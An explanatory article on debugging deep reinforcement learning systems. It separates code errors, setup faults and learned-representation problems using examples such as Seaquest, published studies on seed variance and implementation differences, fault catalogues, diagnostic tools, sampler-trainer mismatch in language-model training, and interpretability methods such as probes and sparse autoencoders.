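# Using interpretability to debug reinforcement learning: telling code errors and setup faults from learned representations

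## What can go wrong in a reinforcement learning system, and why do the causes look alike?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game or a robot simulator, which returns a number called the reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the agent to make actions that led to more reward more likely. In deep reinforcement learning, the agent is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple numerical units whose connection strengths, called weights, change during training. Researchers have trained agents this way to play Go and Atari games, and companies now use the same methods to improve language models.

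Training often fails, usually without an error message. The developer sees reward stay flat, fall or level off too low over training, but the reward curve is a poor guide to what went wrong. Developers ordinarily reread the code, log more numbers and run it again. Interpretability, the study of how a trained network computes its outputs, offers another kind of evidence. The developer inspects the numbers inside the network to find out what it has learned from its environment.

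### Once round the training loop

At each step, the environment gives the agent an observation, such as a screen image or a list of joint angles. The policy is the function that assigns a probability to each action given that observation, and the program draws an action from those probabilities. The environment applies the action and returns a new observation and a reward. After some number of steps, the learner uses the stored experience to update the network's weights, which changes the policy slightly, and the loop repeats. Many learners also train the network to estimate the future reward from a situation, which is called a value function.

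The return is the sum of future rewards, with later rewards counting for less: Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. The advantage of an action is how much better it did than the value function predicted. If the value function predicted 10 and the action led to a return of 12, the advantage is +2, and the learner should make that action more likely.

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely, and removes the incentive to change the policy a lot in one update. PPO maximises the average of min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε)A), where A is an action's advantage, ρ is its new probability divided by its probability when the agent took it, and "clip" forces ρ into the range from 1−ε to 1+ε. With ε at 0.2, once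 an action with a positive advantage has become 20% more likely, making it likelier still does not increase the objective. Most of the experiments below use PPO or its predecessor, trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which explicitly limits how far the policy may move at each update.

### Three causes in one game

In the Atari game Seaquest the player steers a submarine, shoots at fish and has to surface before the oxygen runs out.

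A **code error** means that the program does not compute what its author intended. OpenAI (2017) found one in this game while reproducing DQN, an algorithm that learns the value of each action. The program converted the colour screen to greyscale to save computation, and a wrong coefficient for green made the fish disappear. The program did not crash, but the agent played badly, and the developers found the reason only when they looked at the processed images.

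With a **setup fault**, the code runs as written, but the reward, reward labels, observations, training levels, architecture or hyperparameters (the settings a developer picks before training) are wrong for the task. For example, a DQN agent takes some actions at random so that it tries things it otherwise wouldn't. OpenAI found that the schedule for reducing the share of random actions had a huge effect on performance, and settled on lowering it to 10% over the first million steps and to 1% over the next 24 million. If a developer cut it to 1% almost at once, the code would still run as written, but the agent might never discover that surfacing the submarine increases its reward.

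A **learned representation** is what the trained network encodes about its input and uses to act. The weights store it, and it becomes visible in the activations, the numbers that units inside the network output for a given input. For example, a Seaquest agent might be able to see the fish and explore plenty, but its network might still learn to track fish closely and the oxygen gauge hardly at all. The agent would shoot well but suffocate at about the same point in every game.

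All three submarines score poorly, but the three categories of cause are not quite parallel. Every trained network has learned representations, good or bad, and a code error or a setup fault can produce a bad one. Code errors differ from setup faults in what the developer intended. The same wrong constant is a code error if someone mistyped it and a setup fault if someone chose it.

### A fault anywhere reaches everything

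As Patterson, Neumann and colleagues stress in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, a reinforcement learning agent generates its own training data. The quality of that data depends on what the agent learned earlier, so an error can spread to later data, whereas in supervised learning, where a network learns from a fixed set of labelled examples, a bad label leaves the other examples unchanged. In the missing-fish example, the submarine dies early, so the stored experience consists of short, bad games. The value estimates fitted to those games are low everywhere, and the policy has little to improve on and produces more short, bad games. By the time the developer looks at the plot, every component is giving odd numbers, and the reward doesn't show the order in which they went wrong.

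The loss, the error that training is meant to reduce, is also an unreliable warning sign. In supervised learning, it generally falls as the network improves. Bouchoucha, Haj Yahmed and colleagues (2024) point out in *Toward Debugging Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs with RLExplorer* that in reinforcement learning the data keep changing during training, so the trend of the loss need not match how well the agent performs.

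*Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* describes one developer's attempt to rebuild a system that learns from human judgements of video clips, using a second network to predict the reward. Training kept failing, and it took a couple of months to trace the problem to the normalisation (rescaling) of rewards and pixels. The reward predictor's accuracy had looked fine throughout. Later the developer corrected a mistake in how the predictor applied dropout, a technique that randomly switches off units during training. The correction broke training completely, and again the predictor's accuracy did not change. So worse training results after a change don't prove that the change was wrong. A likely reason in such cases, which OpenAI mentions, is that a developer who tunes settings around an undiagnosed bug will probably arrive at different settings from those the correct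 program needs.

### The same program, a different seed

Chance can also produce differences that look like the effect of a code change. A program starts its random number generator from a number called the seed, which fixes the network's initial weights and the random events of training. Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, ran TRPO ten times on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, changing only the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two average curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and a t-test on the difference gave p = 0.0016.

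This was one split of ten runs on one task, so it showed what can happen but not how often. It was still awkward, because every deep reinforcement learning paper that Henderson and colleagues reviewed, including their own, had used five seeds or fewer. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) noted this in following up the result.

In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) trained two algorithms, PPO and SAC, with 100 seeds on each of 59 simulated control tasks. Only about a third of the resulting score distributions were compatible with a bell curve. Many were lopsided, and some had two separate peaks, one for runs that learned and one for runs that did not. On a task where the agent must swing a pendulum upright, about 30% of PPO runs failed, so a single failed run there is very weak evidence of a bug. Three failures out of three would be stronger evidence,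 since correct code would produce them less than 3% of the time. In their comparison experiments with supervised learning, the middle 90% of runs never spanned more than 5% of the score range.

For language models, the evidence is thinner and mixed. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) reports three near-identical reinforcement learning runs of an 8-billion-parameter model. Their results agreed closely, and most of the remaining variation came from the sampling of test questions. All three runs started from the same already-trained model, which removes one large source of random variation. In *Why2Speak* (2026), by contrast, a measured effect of training was +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 on three seeds under the same reward, and the variation between runs exceeded the difference between the two rewards being compared.

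### The same algorithm, different code

Henderson and colleagues also compared three published implementations of the algorithm TRPO. With the same network and hyperparameters, they averaged 1939, 834 and 205 points on HalfCheetah over five seeds each. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, they scored 2674, 1303 and 2828 in the same order, so the lowest-scoring implementation on HalfCheetah scored highest on Hopper. These gaps could arise without a mistake in any of the three, because the implementations differed in details such as the optimiser they used for the value function.

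Changing a setting, the size of the policy network, did as much damage. PPO scored 2790 on Hopper with two layers of 64 units and 61 with layers of 400 and 300. A developer who saw the second score could easily start looking for a bug. A more useful clue was that each update moved the policy, on average, over 33 times as far with the larger network, as measured by KL divergence, the standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The paper suggested that a larger network may need a different learning rate or clipping range.

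The third case comes closer to a learned fault. On Swimmer, a simulated creature in a fluid, an agent can collect a return of around 130 by curling up and flailing. The reward curve climbs and levels off as it would in successful training, so the problem is visible only in a video of the policy.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, separated the effects of the PPO and TRPO algorithms from the effects of their code. The standard PPO program contained nine additions that the PPO paper barely described or left out, including rescaling the rewards, normalising the observations, setting the initial weights in a special way and gradually lowering the learning rate. The comparison program for TRPO had none of them. The team built the two missing combinations, a bare PPO ("PPO-M") and a TRPO with the additions ("TRPO+"), tuned each, and trained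 at least 80 agents for every average.

| Variant | Additions? | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | yes | 3292 | 2513 | 806 |
| PPO-M | no | 2735 | 2142 | 674 |
| TRPO+ | yes | 3050 | 2466 | 1030 |
| TRPO | no | 2791 | 2043 | 586 |

Giving TRPO the additions closes about half of its gap to PPO on Walker2d and nine tenths of it on Hopper, and puts TRPO well ahead on Humanoid. For each task, Engstrom and colleagues compared the largest effect of switching algorithm with the largest effect of the additions: 242 against 557 points on Walker2d, 99 against 421 on Hopper, and 224 against 444 on Humanoid. Using the largest effects slightly exaggerates the contrast. On Humanoid, the additions raised TRPO's score by 444 points but PPO's by only 132.

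The result was evidence against the original account of why PPO works. Schulman and colleagues reported that PPO's average score over seven tasks was 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without it. Engstrom and colleagues removed the clipping, searched for the best combination of additions, and scored 2867, 2371 and 831 on their three tasks, better than bare PPO on all of them. The two findings can both be true because Schulman and colleagues kept the other settings fixed when they removed clipping in their 2017 test. Clipping seems to matter most when the program hasn't been tuned to work without it.

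Engstrom and colleagues also measured the policies during training. Clipping is supposed to keep ρ close to 1, but in their Humanoid runs the largest values of ρ regularly exceeded the limit. The KL divergence between successive policies kept rising in bare PPO, while in full PPO it peaked halfway through training and then fell. They note that the final reward doesn't show whether an algorithm stays within its limit. Their first implementation also had a bug, which they thank a colleague for finding.

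Better libraries have not solved the problem. Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, gave five popular PPO implementations the same hyperparameters and ran each five times on 56 Atari games. Three of them beat a professional human tester in half of their runs, and the other two did so in fewer than 15%. Even those three differed significantly on nine games. They read the source code line by line and found that one of the three libraries allowed longer episodes by default. Setting the same limit in all three removed the difference in three of the nine games, and lowered an average score in Atlantis from about 2.1 million to 850,000. They found no cause for the differences in the other six games. They then repeated part of an earlier hyperparameter study with a different implementation of its algorithm,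 DDPG, and two of the three conclusions they tested no longer held.

### Broken programs that learn anyway

Some code errors don't disturb the curve. A network trained on slightly wrong data will often learn something close to the right behaviour, because most of the data still support it. OpenAI checked ten popular reimplementations of reinforcement learning algorithms and found that six had subtle bugs, which community members had spotted and the authors had confirmed.

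In *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment–Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning*, Gou and Lu (2026) tested whether reward curves reveal faults. They trained PPO on four simulated control tasks and deliberately corrupted the data passed between the environment and the learner, using up to 23 kinds of fault, including stale observations, zeroed rewards, swapped actions and false episode endings. Each fault affected one value, a fraction of the values, or every value it could reach. Unless a fault corrupted every value it could reach, checking the curve for a minimum improvement caught at most one faulty run in ten, and comparing it with ten healthy seeds caught at most 21%. Random variation between runs explains much of this. On HalfCheetah, corrupting a single value shifted the final return by a median of 85 points, while healthy runs with different seeds had a standard deviation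 of 146.

Of the 728 runs with a planted fault that passed both checks, 723 ended with policies that scored within three standard deviations of healthy ones, or better. Gou and Lu used one trainer, three seeds and tasks that give reward at every step, and they warn that the result may not hold where rewards are rare or a task takes many steps. A bug can also corrupt the training curve, because the program being debugged produces it. When Gou and Lu set every reward to zero, the training log showed a score of 0, the best possible on the pendulum task, but the policies scored between −1196 and −1639 when tested properly. In one mode of Gymnasium 1.3, a widely used library of environments, the episode statistics left out the first reward of nearly every episode until version 1.4 fixed the bug.

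Language-model training has the same problem and involves more software. Much of it uses GRPO, a method related to PPO that needs no value function because it scores each answer against other answers to the same prompt. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes an error in TRL, a popular open-source library whose GRPO code miscalculated a correction ratio in one of its modes. The loss fell normally and the reward rose as expected. A contributor found the error by cross-referencing the code.

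*What Broke &amp; Why* (2026) traces most complaints of broken GRPO to the interfaces between the trainer, the program that generates text and the library that spreads work across machines. In one of its examples, a compressed copy of the model generated the answers to save time. Rounding from the compression shifted the probabilities enough to put 18.6% of the token ratios outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2. The trainer clipped those tokens, even though clipping is a PPO safeguard meant to respond to changes from learning.

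Silent bugs also occur in supervised training. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) found one that discarded most of the gradient, the signal used to update the weights, whenever the trainer split a batch into several parts. Such bugs are harder to notice in reinforcement learning because chance alone can produce a disappointing learning curve.

### Tools for looking inside

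Each point on a reward curve summarizes a batch of games as one number. The network's activations hold far more detail, and researchers have four main ways of reading them. All four examine the trained network, so any conclusion about the program that trained it requires a further inference. A probe environment, despite its name, is an ordinary debugging tool, a tiny task with a known right answer that tests one part of the code.

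A **probe** is a small model trained to read a chosen fact from the activations. For Seaquest, a researcher would record activations over many frames, note the true oxygen level in each, and fit a simple formula, often a weighted sum, to predict that level. If the formula predicts well on new frames, the activations contain the oxygen level in a readable form, but the policy may not use it. A failed probe is even weaker evidence, because the network may store the fact in a form too complicated for the formula. Probes are also limited to the facts the researcher chose to test.

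**Attribution** divides credit for an output among the inputs or internal units that led to it. A common version estimates how much the probability of "go up" would change if each pixel changed slightly, and shows the results as a heat map over the screen. This can reveal that a decision depended on the fish and not the gauge. It covers one decision at a time, and the result depends on the method and on the researcher's choice of neutral comparison, such as a black screen. The heat map also shows only which parts of the screen influenced the decision, not how the network interpreted them.

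A **sparse autoencoder** can reveal information in a network's activations that the researcher did not expect or name in advance. It is a second network, trained to reconstruct each set of activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary, with a penalty for using many at once. Each entry, called a feature, is a direction in activation space that ideally responds to one recognisable thing, such as a diver or a low gauge. The reconstruction is never exact, so it may leave out something important. The features also depend on the dictionary's size and the strength of the penalty, and each feature's name is a person's guess based on the examples that activate it.

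An **intervention** is a deliberate change to activations or weights, made to test whether a feature causes a behaviour. *Understanding RL Vision* describes editing a game-playing agent's weights by hand to blind it to certain hazards, then checking which hazards made it fail. Of the four tools, this gives the most direct evidence of cause, because researchers change something and see whether the behaviour changes too. However, the edit may disturb other features or push the network into a state that no real game would produce. If the submarine surfaces once a researcher strengthens its oxygen feature, the result locates the fault in the network, but a typo, a bad schedule or bad luck could still have caused it.

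## How far does ordinary debugging get without looking inside the network?

Developers usually start debugging without looking inside the network. They run the program on tasks with a known answer, check it against lists of common mistakes, and log other signals besides the reward. These methods find many code errors and some setup faults, so interpretability is worth the effort only when it reveals something they don't.

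### Five tiny tasks

Bugs are hard to find on a full-size task because each run may take hours and nobody knows what values to expect along the way. In a blog post on debugging reinforcement learning, Andy Jones recommended starting with five probe environments instead. Each one adds something to the one before, so the first failure points to the part of the program that the addition relies on.

1. **One action, one step, a constant observation and a reward of 1.** Only the value function has anything to learn, and it should settle at 1. If it doesn't, the fault is in the value loss or the optimiser.
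2. **The observation is now +1 or −1 at random, and the reward equals it.** A program that learned the constant but fails here has probably broken backpropagation, the step that carries the error back through the network's layers. Pairing rewards with the wrong observations would also cause this failure, since the network would find no pattern and predict about 0 for both.
3. **Two steps, with observation 0 and then 1, and a reward of 1 only at the end.** The value should be 1 at the second observation and γ at the first, so 0.99 if γ is 0.99. Failure here points to the discounting. An estimate of 0 for the first observation suggests that the later reward never reached it, and an estimate of 1 suggests that the program left out γ.
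4. **Two actions and a constant observation, where one action earns +1 and the other −1.** This is the first task that tests the policy. If the agent doesn't learn the better action, the fault is in the advantage calculation, the policy loss or the policy update. The developer can check each by hand. At the start the policy picks both actions equally often and the average reward is 0, so the advantages should be close to +1 and −1.
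5. **Two actions and a random observation, where the right action depends on the observation.** The policy should learn the right action for both observations, and the value of both should rise to 1. If the first four tasks worked and the value function fails here, Jones suspected that the program was feeding it stale experience.

AgileRL's *Debugging Reinforcement Learning*, the documentation of an open-source library, credits Jones's post and provides ready-made versions of such tasks, including some with image observations, continuous actions or several agents. AgileRL's *LLM Probe Environments* applies the idea to language models. In the simplest task, the model must always answer with the same digit. In the next, the model sees 1, 2 or 3 and must answer 2, 3 or 1 respectively. Later tasks involve arithmetic and moving through a space over several turns.

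The evidence for probe environments comes from developers' experience rather than a measured success rate. These environments can also only catch bugs that affect such tiny tasks. A one-step task won't reveal a mistake in handling episodes that reach a time limit. Basic probe tasks also wouldn't reveal the greyscale bug that hid the fish in Seaquest, because they have no colour screen to convert.

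Jones also suggested keeping the real environment and simplifying the agent instead. A cheat agent is given information that the ordinary agent has to work out, such as the direction of the goal in a maze. If it succeeds where the ordinary agent fails, the ordinary agent is probably having trouble extracting that information from its observations. If both fail, the environment or the learning code may be at fault. An automaton is a hand-written agent that learns nothing, such as a submarine that surfaces whenever the gauge is low and otherwise shoots at the nearest fish. If a sensible automaton earns a very low reward, the learning algorithm can't be the cause.

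Unit tests check single functions. A developer might give the return calculation the rewards 0, 0 and 1 with γ at 0.5, and check that it outputs 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The test takes a second to run and involves no randomness, so a failure can't be due to an unlucky seed.

### What developers get wrong

The tests can look for the types of mistake listed in *Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs*, for which Nikanjam, Morovati and colleagues (2021) reviewed 329 Stack Overflow questions and 432 closed GitHub issues. They discarded general programming mistakes, faults in the libraries themselves and cases whose cause they couldn't establish. The remaining 27 faults fall into 11 types, which concern interaction with the environment (forgetting to reset it between episodes), exploration, network updates (updating the wrong network) and the output layer.

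One of the 27 came from a developer training a DQN agent on CartPole, a task where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. The score stalled at a mediocre level. The agent always took the action with the highest estimated value and never explored. The accepted answer made the agent act randomly with probability 2^(−n/30) in episode n, which is every step at the start, half the steps by episode 30 and about one in a thousand by episode 300. Nikanjam and colleagues surveyed 19 practitioners, and 63% said they had encountered missing exploration and found it both serious and hard to fix, the highest share for any type of fault.

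The team also wrote DRLinter, a program that checks DQN source code against rules without running it. On 21 faulty programs, 15 of them with faults the team had planted, it found 75% of the faults and raised no false alarms. A tool like this can detect a missing exploration step, but it can't determine whether the exploration rate suits the task.

*µPRL* (Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) studied developers who use ready-made algorithms instead of writing their own. Its catalogue of 48 fault types, built from 2,787 posts, includes only six of the earlier 11. Most are setup faults. A badly designed reward function was the most frequent, with 15 cases. Four others had seven cases each: a poor discount factor, observations that omit something the agent needs, missing reward scaling, and missing or poor observation normalisation. Using a trusted library seems to remove many code errors but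 leave the developer with choices that no test of the code can check.

The faults were hard to classify. Members of Thomas's team often disagreed at first about what kind of fault a post described, even with its accepted answer in front of them. Before they discussed their labels, their agreement was 0.546 on Krippendorff's alpha, a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Discussion raised it to 0.926.

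Both catalogues are also biased towards problems that someone solved. Nikanjam and colleagues excluded 1,743 Stack Overflow questions because they had no accepted answer, more than five times as many as they kept. A failure gets into a catalogue like this when someone can identify a line of code or a setting to change. If the network had learned something odd, there might be no such fix, and the question would be more likely to go unanswered.

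A catalogue also lets researchers plant realistic faults, a practice known as fault injection. Thomas and colleagues used their list to derive 15 ways of damaging a training program and automated eight, such as changing the discount factor or delaying the start of learning. They train each damaged agent alongside a healthy one with the same seed and compare how often the two fail on a set of test scenarios. The set detects the fault if the difference is significant in at least half of the pairs, leaving out pairs where the healthy agent did worse. The method measures how good the test scenarios are and doesn't diagnose faults, but it controls for the seed, which many comparisons of reward curves don't do.

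### Diagnosis from training signals

RLExplorer, a tool built by Bouchoucha and colleagues, monitors a program during training and suggests possible causes for the symptoms it detects. It records rewards, observations, actions and their probabilities, episode lengths, the exploration rate and the value targets. It also reads the network's weights, biases, gradients and activations. The developer chooses which checks to run and how often, and each warning includes an explanation and possible fixes. The table below lists some of the rules. The target network in the fourth row is a second copy of the network, updated only occasionally, which DQN uses to calculate steadier targets.

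| Signal | Symptom | Causes the tool lists |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness of the agent's choices | Stays flat, drops suddenly or swings widely | Wrong targets or gradients; exploration has stopped; learning rate too high |
| Actions | More than 10 identical actions | Agent stuck in a local optimum, or drawn to random noise |
| Uncertainty of the network | Outputs vary by more than 0.5 when random units are off | Too little exploration; wrong gradient |
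| Target network | Out of step with the main network | Networks mixed up; update missing or badly timed |
| Exploration rate | Falls too fast | Poor schedule or faulty update |
| Value targets | Differ from the tool's own calculation | Wrong formula |

The rule for value targets is close to a unit test, and a violation points to one formula. The uncertainty rule is much less specific because it can be triggered by too little exploration, which is usually a setup fault, or by a wrong gradient, which is a code error. Bouchoucha and colleagues acknowledge that one symptom often has several possible causes, and that their mapping from warnings to causes may not always hold.

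RLExplorer diagnosed 10 of the 12 known faults (83%) in 11 faulty programs from Stack Overflow, and added about 16% to the running time. It caught the missing exploration in the CartPole program from the earlier catalogue, and also warned about abnormal randomness and high uncertainty, both plausible effects of the same mistake. It missed a wrong calculation of the discounted reward, although it did warn that the final reward was far below the maximum. It also missed the lack of activation functions in a network. The sample is narrow, since ten of the 11 programs used DQN and nine of them played CartPole. The team checked the extra warnings by hand and judged them relevant, but did not systematically measure how often the tool raises false alarms.

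In a second test, 15 practitioners looked for five faults that the team had planted in a short CartPole program. The faults were poor initial weights, poor initial biases, using the target network to pick actions, never updating the target network, and reducing exploration too quickly. Participants had 15 minutes to debug by hand and then 10 minutes with RLExplorer. They found an average of 0.87 faults by hand, with six participants finding none, and 3.13 with the tool.

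The design somewhat favours the tool. Everyone debugged by hand first, so they knew the program better by the time they got RLExplorer, and no comparison group kept working by hand for the last 10 minutes. The team had also marked where the faults were, so participants only had to work out what was wrong. In a real program, finding the location often takes most of the effort. Practice probably doesn't explain all of a gap this large, but the figure of 3.6 shouldn't be applied to ordinary projects.

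RLExplorer also looks partly inside the network, because it reads weights and activations. But it uses them to check for problems such as vanishing gradients, not to test whether a unit responds to the angle of the pole.

In *Towards Robust LLM Post-Training*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to diagnose faults in language model training from signals such as reward, KL divergence, response length and the randomness of the model's outputs. They injected 16 types of fault into the training of a model on arithmetic-style problems, collecting 768 faulty runs and 11 normal ones. The classifier identified the type of fault with a macro-F1 of 85.5% for obvious faults and 42.2% for subtle ones. Macro-F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and weights every type equally; guessing among 16 types would score about 6%. The hardest faults to detect were in credit assignment,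 such as noisy advantage estimates, where the curves looked close to healthy.

Zhang and colleagues' results look better than those of Gou and Lu, who found that reward curves missed most of their planted faults, partly because Zhang and colleagues used other signals besides the reward. They also kept a faulty run only if it showed the pattern they expected from that fault, which excluded runs where the fault had no visible effect. Several of their fault types, including "entropy collapse" and "reward collapse", describe what the curve does, so a developer with the correct label may still have to find the cause.

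A failure can also start after training, when the code and the policy are both fine. *Diagnosing Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning based Systems* (Natan, Stern and Kalech, 2026) presents a benchmark of such cases in seven standard environments, including CartPole and the Atari games Pong and Breakout. Natan and colleagues took trained policies and swapped some of the chosen actions for others before the environment received them, as a broken motor might. The task is to work out what failed from the recorded states, the policy and a simulator. This is fairly easy if neither the policy nor the environment involves chance, because the simulator gives the exact state that should have followed. If both involve chance, many combinations of action and outcome could explain the same record.

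### Swapping in perfect parts

In *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms*, Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2019) replaced parts of a learning algorithm with ideal versions to see which part limited its performance. They studied Q-learning, the family of algorithms that includes DQN. Q-learning estimates Q(s, a), the expected return after taking action a in situation s. In each round, the program calculates targets y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next situation s′, and trains the network to match them.

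Several things could spoil this. The network may be too small to fit the targets, or the program may have too few samples and overfit to them. The targets also change during training because they depend on the network itself, and the mix of situations shifts as the policy changes. In an ordinary run, all of these problems occur at once.

Fu and colleagues used eight tasks small enough for a computer to list every situation and calculate the correct Q-values. Their Exact-FQI algorithm computes the target for every situation and action using the true rules of the environment, so it has no sampling error. Sampled-FQI estimates the targets from a limited number of samples. Replay-FQI draws its samples from a store of past experience, which makes it very similar to DQN. If Sampled-FQI performs worse than Exact-FQI, sampling is the cause.

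Network size mattered a lot. Small networks fell well short of the best solution they could have represented, so learning was a problem as well as capacity. This is probably because the network has to fit every intermediate set of targets on the way to the answer. The networks also overfit. More samples helped, and too many training steps per sample made results worse, but large networks still did better overall.

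The moving targets, which researchers had often blamed for instability, did little harm on their own. Fu and colleagues slowed them down by mixing the new target with the old estimate, αy + (1−α)Q. In theory, each exact round shrinks the largest error to at most 1−α+αγ of its previous size. With γ at 0.99, the guaranteed reduction per round is 1% when α is 1 and only 0.1% when α is 0.1. Setting α to 1 worked best in most cases, and only the two smallest networks gained slightly from slowing down. Shifts in the mix of situations also had little relation to performance. Divergence, where the estimates grow without limit, occurred in 0.9% of the experiments.

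A developer can test part of a program by replacing the learned value function with correct values on a small task, or the sampled data with complete data. If the agent recovers, the replaced part was limiting it. This works only where someone can supply the correct values or complete data, which rules out most tasks people want to solve. It also doesn't show whether the replaced part had a code error or was correctly coded but too weak.

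### Two programs, one set of weights

Language-model training has added a fault that hardly existed in game-playing systems. To save time, developers generate answers with one program, such as vLLM or SGLang, and calculate updates with another, such as FSDP or Megatron. Both load the same weights, so they should assign the same probability to every token (a word or piece of a word). Yao, Liu and colleagues found that the probabilities differ, and that for some tokens one program gave a probability of 1 and the other 0. As a result, the learner trains on text from a slightly different policy than the one it is updating, even though each program may work correctly on its own.

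The differences come from rounding. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the two programs split up their sums differently. Mixture-of-experts models are affected most, because they send each token through a few specialised sub-networks, and a tiny rounding difference can change which ones are used.

To check whether the sampler and trainer agree, the developer runs the sampler's tokens through the trainer before any update and subtracts the sampler's log-probability for each token from the trainer's: δ = log p(trainer) − log p(sampler). δ should be 0 for every token. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example from an 8-billion-parameter model answering a maths problem. Most tokens in the sentence matched closely, but after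 "The problem states", the sampler produced "that", while the trainer's most likely continuation was a colon and a new line.

To test whether such differences matter, the same paper compares ordinary vLLM with a new sampler whose probabilities match the trainer's exactly. With a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, the run using ordinary vLLM improved until step 280. Its training reward then fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and its score on held-out competition problems fell from 0.293 to 0.067. The run using the matched sampler reached 0.753 on training reward and 0.534 on the held-out problems. Since only the sampler differed, this is strong evidence that the mismatch caused the collapse.

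The usual logs can miss a mismatch between the sampler's and the trainer's probabilities. In a GRPO experiment with a smaller model, the training reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over the first 650 steps, while the logged KL divergence stayed almost flat. The trainer recalculated the old probabilities itself, so the logged figure compared two sets of trainer probabilities and left out the sampler's. Averaging also hides the mismatch. The mean size of δ, the difference between the two programs' log probabilities for a token, was small in every batch, but for a few tokens it was close to 1, which means that one program's probability was about 2.7 times the other's.

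When the sampler passed on its own probabilities, the KL divergence rose visibly, but the reward still dropped to about 0.4. According to the paper, this happens because the trainer improves its own version of the policy, and the improvement doesn't fully carry over to the sampler. In the first ten steps of a separate test, 17.3% of token probabilities moved in the wrong direction for the sign of their advantage after an update, compared with none when using the matched sampler.

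How large a mismatch between the trainer's and sampler's probabilities should worry a developer depends on how confident the model is. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, show that the ratio of the trainer's probability p to the sampler's equals p + (1−p)e^ε, where ε is the gap between the two in log-odds, log(p/(1−p)). When ε is 1, the ratio is a harmless-looking 1.02 if p is 0.99, but 2.5 if p is 0.1. An alarm based on the ratio would therefore go off mostly on tokens the model was unsure about and miss equally large log-odds gaps on tokens it was confident about. Yu and colleagues found that the spread of ε barely depends on confidence, so ε is a better quantity to monitor. In an ordinary model, ε stayed close to 0, as expected from rounding error, while in a mixture-of-experts model a few values were very large.

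Developers can correct for the mismatch or remove it. *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems* proposed weighting each token by the ratio of the two probabilities, with a cap so that a few extreme tokens don't dominate the update. Yu and colleagues instead made the cap tighter for tokens the model is confident about, and got the best average among the methods they compared on three mixture-of-experts models. To remove the mismatch, developers can make the two programs agree to the last bit, but vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* reported that training then ran 2.4 times slower. That slowdown is acceptable for a short diagnostic run but a serious drawback for a long one.

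### When every check passes

Suppose a Seaquest program passes every test. It learns all five probe environments, its value targets match a separate calculation, and a hand-written policy that surfaces in time earns a good reward. The trained agent still runs out of oxygen with every seed.

A developer can also cover the oxygen gauge on the screen and check whether the agent plays differently. If it doesn't, the agent isn't using the gauge. The developer can then train a second agent that receives the oxygen level as a number. If that agent surfaces for air, reading the gauge from the screen was probably the hard part. But testing a guess this way takes a new training run, or several to allow for chance, and the result describes a new network instead of the one that failed.

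Neither experiment shows what the original network has learned. It may be unable to pick out the gauge, in which case a sharper image might help. Or it may detect the oxygen level but never have connected it with surfacing, and would then need more experience of surfacing in time.

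## What would each kind of failure look like from the inside?

To tell whether the Seaquest agent misses the oxygen gauge or ignores it, a developer can trace the oxygen level from the observation to the reward. The same method works for any fact an agent needs. Velocity is a useful example because it can go missing at every stage. A Pong agent needs to know the ball's direction, but a single frame shows only its position (Hausknecht and Stone, 2015, *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*).

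### Following velocity through the network

The developer asks four questions in order. A "no" narrows the search but leaves other explanations open.

| Question | A "no" suggests | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Is velocity in the network's input? | A preprocessing bug, or a design that gives the network one frame | Nothing may be wrong, if the network has a memory |
| Can a probe read it from the activations? | The network hasn't learned to compute it | Wrong labels, too simple a probe, too small a network, too little training, scrambled rewards |
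| Does changing it there change the action? | The policy ignores it | The edit missed the copy the policy uses, or velocity doesn't matter in the situations tested |
| Does that action earn reward? | A badly chosen reward, or a bug in calculating it | The reward comes too late or too rarely, or the environment received a different action |

**The input.** DQN receives the last four frames, which show how the ball is moving. Hausknecht and Stone gave their agent one frame at a time but used a recurrent network, which carries some activations forward from step to step. Their agent did roughly as well as DQN on average over nine Atari games. In the platform game CoinRun, the agent has to know its own velocity to play optimally. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) found that agents could learn from stacked frames or with a recurrent network, but learned fastest when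 two small squares painted in the corner of the screen showed the velocity directly. Giving a single frame to a network without memory is a setup fault. If the developer meant to stack the last four frames but the program stacks the latest one four times, that is a code error, and the agent is equally unable to see the ball's direction.

A bug report on GitHub, *Contact forces are zero in Ant-v2/v3*, describes a real failure at this point. Ant is a simulated four-legged robot whose observation contains 111 numbers. The last 84 should have held the contact forces on the robot's body, but with version 2.0 of the physics simulator MuJoCo they were always zero, even though the robot was standing on the ground. Printing the observation was enough to reveal this. The bug was in the environment software, so a user whose own code was correct could still train an agent without those forces. Ant's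 reward also subtracts a contact cost calculated from the same forces, so the bug corrupted both the observation and the reward.

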